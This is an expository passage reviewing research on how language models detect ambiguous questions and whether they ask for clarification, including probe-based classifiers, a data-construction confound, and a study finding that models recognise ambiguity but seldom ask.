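A system must detect that a question is ambiguous before it can ask the user what it means, and detection results vary widely. The method from *From Answers to Interpretations*, which compares possible meanings without answering the question, had an average AUC of 0.633 on three benchmarks. The best method that compared answers had 0.609 and generated 4 to 26 times as much text. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect (1.0), so a system that relied on either method would often ask for clarification unnecessarily and miss many ambiguous questions.

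In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report far better detection of ambiguity in medical questions. They took clear exam questions and had a language model rewrite them with details missing or vague. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two versions from the answering model's internal activations. The classifier had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00, while common single scores, such as the entropy of the answers, mostly had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.65.

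Part of that success may come from how they made the data. All the ambiguous questions were machine rewrites and all the clear ones were originals, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used similar internal features on questions that people had actually asked, the AUC was only 0.71 to 0.73.

Liu and colleagues also measured how their classifier affected answer accuracy. When it flagged a question, they replaced the question with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Averaged over four small models and three sets of questions, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. On one set, it rose from 48.6% to 59.4%, compared with only 51.7% when the model itself decided whether to ask.

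Using the ambiguity score to decide when to ask for details therefore worked better than relying on the model's own judgement. But every question in this test was ambiguous, so a system that always asked for details would have received the clear version every time, without any uncertainty score. A fair test would include clear questions and penalize unnecessary requests.

Detecting ambiguity also doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models requested clarification at most about 5% of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but less likely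 to ask for clarification.

The gap arose partly because the prompt told the models to answer. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so following their own judgement would have led to many needless requests for clarification. Su and Cardie think training is another cause, because people reward models for answers that look helpful. If that is right, a better uncertainty estimate would not be enough to change what the models do. Developers would also have to reward them for asking when a question is unclear.
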